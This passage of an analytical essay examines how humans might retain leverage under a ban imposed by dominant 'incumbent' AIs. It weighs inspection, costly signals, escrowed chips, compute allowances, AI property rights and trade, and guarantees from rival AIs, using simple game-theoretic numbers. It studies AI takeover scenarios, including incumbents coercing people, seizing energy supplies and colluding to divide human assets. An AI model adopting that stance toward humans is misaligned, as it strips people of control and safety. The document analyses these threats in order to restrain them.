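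A sealed meter works only on chips that have one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a state checking another's AI has to establish both that the systems it knows about are acceptable and that there are no others. To rule out secret data centres, inspectors might have to track large amounts of compute across the whole country, which would expose many of the sites the meter was meant to protect.

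Ordinary uses of computing make the problem worse. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma for states that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. A cluster might analyse hospital scans in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. Inspectors could either look closely enough to tell the two uses apart, and see patients' records in the process, or restrict both.

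Both sides would also have to trust the meter, and each might suspect a hidden function in one that the other had designed.

If the incumbents became much stronger than humans, people might find inspection easier to accept. Once the incumbents could find every data centre without help, they would learn little new from a visit, but this would be because people no longer had any secrets worth protecting.

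### What a sign of restraint has to cost

Frightened people hide chips, and in the spiral model this frightens the incumbents in turn. Incumbents that wanted only security could try to prevent this spiral by showing that they meant no harm. Just saying so would achieve little, because hostile incumbents could say the same.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) finds that a risky gesture can reassure the other side if trustworthy parties will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Kydd applies this to Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tests Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and finds strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted.

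Suppose cooperation with humans is worth 10 to peaceful incumbents, while being trusted is worth only 4 to hostile ones. Giving up something worth 6, such as some weapons, would distinguish the two, because only peaceful incumbents would do it. But if being trusted would let hostile incumbents take everything later, it might be worth 50 to them. They would then give up anything that peaceful incumbents would give up.

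Patell and Guest reach this conclusion about a state with decisive power. They imagine the United States is about to build AI strong enough to threaten other countries' survival, and ask how it could persuade those countries not to attack first. Money already spent is weak evidence of peaceful intent, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from being left alone until it is ready. A peaceful state might also change its mind once it had the power, or change its leaders.

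They are more hopeful about penalties that fall only on a state that breaks its word. In their model, if a state would gain 50 by abusing its power, a penalty of at least 50 is enough to make even an aggressive state keep its promise. Peaceful and aggressive states would make the same promise, so other countries would not learn which kind they faced, but they would be safe from both.

A penalty that large is hard to find. Governments usually risk their reputation when they break a promise, but American voters might not punish a president for betraying an adversary, and foreign countries might no longer be able to punish one. Incumbent AIs would have no voters, so Patell and Guest's proposals for Congress and for official appointments would have no obvious equivalent under a ban. Only other incumbents might be able to punish an incumbent AI that broke its promise.

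Escrow applies better to this case. In ordinary escrow, a third party holds something valuable until both sides have done what they promised. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Incumbents could similarly place some of their data centres where humans could destroy them, with locks that stopped people from running their own models on the chips.

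Leaving some of the incumbents' chips where people could destroy them would give people new leverage to replace what they had lost, but that leverage could fade quickly. If the incumbents left 30% of their chips within human reach and then built ten times their original total elsewhere, the chips within reach would make up only about 3% of the new total. The incumbents might also recapture the chips before anyone could destroy them. And people could misuse their leverage by threatening to destroy the chips to get something the agreement had never promised, which would give the incumbents a reason to take the chips back.

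An automatic penalty would address the reluctance to punish. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest imagine a similar rule built into machines, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres if their owner strikes first. Incumbents could fit such a switch to the data centres that run their enforcement, but people might fake an attack to set it off.

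"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A simpler version is a weapon that does not work outside a set area. Police robots that could not leave the grounds of a data centre would frighten people less than robots that could go anywhere. But this would reassure people only if they knew that the incumbents had no unrestricted robots and could not quickly build any.

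Another proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. Incumbents would have to change their own goals. This could be the strongest guarantee of all if humans could verify the change, but nobody can yet do so reliably, and the incumbents might later build successors without the same goals.

Patell and Guest are most optimistic when other countries doubt that the United States will ever gain decisive power, or expect to catch up eventually. Reassurance then has to last only until the danger passes. Humans under a ban would already know who was stronger, and the ban would exist to stop them from catching up, so any reassurance might have to last indefinitely.

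### A legal allowance of compute

People have less reason to evade a ban that lets them do some of what they want. If the law let every laboratory use a limited amount of compute and do some kinds of research, denying them the rest would be less likely to lead to evasion. The incumbents would have to accept that this leaves humans some means of building AI.

Suppose the value a laboratory gets from compute is the square root of the number of units it has, so each extra unit helps less. Suppose also that it could secretly obtain 16 units. If the laboratory is allowed no compute, the hidden units add √16 = 4 to that value. If it is allowed 9 units, they add only √25 − √9 = 2.

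There are 1,000 laboratories, and their expected losses from being caught are spread evenly from 0 to 5. A laboratory hides chips if it would gain more than it expects to lose. Each laboratory that hides chips adds 0.001 percentage points to the yearly chance that humans build a dangerous rival, and each unit of allowance adds 0.02 points across all laboratories.

| Allowance | Laboratories that evade | Risk from evasion | Risk from permitted work | Total yearly risk |
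|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0.80% | 0 | 0.80% |
| 9 | 400 | 0.40% | 0.18% | 0.58% |
| 36 | about 240 | 0.24% | 0.72% | 0.96% |

Here, a moderate allowance makes the incumbents safer than a total ban would, and it leaves people better off. If permitted work were three times as risky, an allowance of 9 would raise the total risk to 0.94%, but an allowance of 1 would still lower it to about 0.68%.

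The result depends heavily on whether evaders can combine their hidden chips with their legal ones. A laboratory that added its allowance of 9 units to 16 hidden units would have 25. If the danger rose in proportion, the risk from evasion would be about 0.63%, the total risk would be about 0.81%, and the allowance would lose its advantage over a total ban. An allowance therefore works best when inspections can keep legal chips separate from hidden ones.

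Better algorithms would also erode it. If the gain is 2.5-fold each year, as Tadepalli estimates, after two years 9 units would do the work that 56 do now. The incumbents would probably want to cut the allowance, and people would see the cut as a broken promise unless both sides had already agreed on a schedule.

An allowance of AI compute could preserve people's skills and give companies and their customers a stake in legal AI. Commercial demand helped end American encryption controls, but incumbents would have less reason to listen to human companies than the American government did.

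### Rights and trade

Losing leverage would matter less if the incumbents earned more by trading with people than by coercing them. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can, so that both sides profit from peace. They have in mind a world where humans still own the AIs and can delete them, and they start from a game with these payoffs:

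| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gains by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0, and if it doesn't, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. In this pattern, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

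Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be deleted would be unreliable because it makes AIs better off only by making humans worse off, so humans would always be tempted to take it back. For the same reason, incumbents would be tempted to break a promise not to harm people.

Trade is different because both sides gain. In one example, each small exchange is worth 3 to each side, and courts can enforce it because so little is at stake. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

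This calculation treats a distant exchange as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally mean only that more exchanges were needed, but this isn't always true. If each exchange counts for 99.9% as much as the one before, trading forever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.999) = 3,000, so no number of exchanges will reach 5,000. Trade is the better choice only if each exchange counts for more than 99.94% as much as the one before. With daily exchanges, this is a modest requirement, because the two sides would only have to value next year about 80% as much as this year, but with monthly exchanges they would have to value it more than 99% as much.

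Even when trade is worth more than conflict, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting AIs rights early, while they are too weak to be dangerous. Humans could take everything these AIs produced, so giving up a share would be a sign of good intentions.

A ban would reverse the roles, so the incumbents would be the ones who had to respect property and contracts, in this case those of humans. The game is symmetric, so the case for trade still applies. But so does some of Salib and Goldstein's advice about controlling AIs. They oppose giving AIs broad privacy rights, because AIs could use privacy to develop new abilities and hide their strength. Incumbents could make the same argument against privacy for human laboratories. Salib and Goldstein would also make AIs' rights conditional on duties, such as recording how they use compute.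 A similar arrangement for humans might let fines replace some of the searches, since people with property have something to lose by evading the ban.

There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a long history of trading. In an experiment, Israelis randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But these were humans dealing with other humans, and incumbents might have far less need to trade with humans.

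Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs might trade with people even after becoming better than them at every task. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays an accountant $300. An AI that is short of chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for more valuable work.

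If the AI were short of energy instead, people would be competing with it for what it needed most. It could do the work with less energy than people need to live, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. They also concede that trade would not protect people from an AI that needs nothing from them and can defeat them with almost no effort or loss. They think only an extraordinarily powerful AI could reach that point.

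### Guarantees from rival AIs

The incumbents could protect people by punishing any incumbent that began to take more than the ban allowed. That would stop some harsher measures even if humans could do nothing themselves.

Suppose three incumbents each hold 30 units of resources and humans hold 6. If one incumbent takes all 6, it will have 36 against its rivals' 30. Each rival might fear this enough to spend 2 units on stopping it. But if the three divide the humans' 6 units equally, each gains 2 and the balance between them stays the same. The incumbents would therefore have reason to punish one of them for taking the units alone, but no selfish reason to object to sharing them.

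An asset owned by humans might be safer if it could not be divided. If humans owned the only factory that made a vital component, each incumbent might rather leave the factory with them than let a rival have it. Humans would be most secure when the incumbents were evenly matched, could see what the others were doing, and did not trust one another to share fairly.

AIs might be able to make such guarantees more convincing than any human treaty. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how AIs might make credible commitments that depend on each other's commitments. For example, an AI could demand everything if it could prove that the other would give way, and otherwise insist on at least half. Under a ban, an incumbent AI might bind itself to defend humans if another attacked them.

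Nothing in DiGiovanni's model gives an AI a reason to make that promise. The model covers only two AIs at a time and leaves out the value of a good reputation, which might be the best reason for keeping promises to a weaker group. The ability to make binding promises could also harm people, because it would help the incumbents agree on how to divide what humans owned. Incumbents that had already agreed on a joint ban would have shown that they could cooperate against human interests.

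People might offer one incumbent their labour or sites for its data centres in exchange for protection. The other incumbents could see this as a threat to the balance between them and demand an end to it. The protecting incumbent would also be tempted to ignore its rivals' minor abuses, because it would value peace with them more than preventing a small injustice to humans.

### Which brakes survive a large gap in power

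| Brake | Link it weakens | If the incumbents become far stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Early agreement | From lost leverage to worse terms | Fails unless some penalty outlasts human strength |
| Narrow inspection | From monitoring to lost leverage | Easier to accept, but protects less |
| Costly restraint | From fear to evasion | Works only while humans hold something the incumbents would hate to lose |
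| Legal allowance | From denial to evasion | Safer to grant, but incumbents can withdraw it |
| Rights and trade | From lost leverage to coercion | Lasts while human work is worth more than seizing human resources |
| Rival AIs | From one incumbent's ambition to harsher control | Can last if the incumbents stay evenly matched |

Guarantees from rivals are unusual because they depend more on the balance among the AIs than on human strength. They would still weaken if the incumbents grew so much that humans' resources no longer affected that balance. Taking 6 units from humans matters when each rival has 30, but hardly at all when each has 30,000.

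If a human-built rival became a tenth as dangerous, all the risks in the earlier example would fall by a factor of ten. Granting 9 units would then expose the incumbents to a yearly risk of only about 0.06%, but the advantage of this allowance over a total ban would also shrink, from 0.22 percentage points to 0.022. Incumbents would have little reason either to refuse an allowance or to offer one, so a slight concern for people might be enough for them to grant it.

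While humans still had leverage, they could use it to get protections that depended less on their future strength, such as chips held in escrow or a vital factory that no incumbent trusted another to own. Patell and Guest similarly suggest combining several measures that would each be too weak alone. But many of these protections could fail together if the incumbents built power stations and chip factories that ran without people. The incumbents would then no longer need human labour, the chips in escrow would soon be a tiny share of the total, and the factory would no longer be vital.
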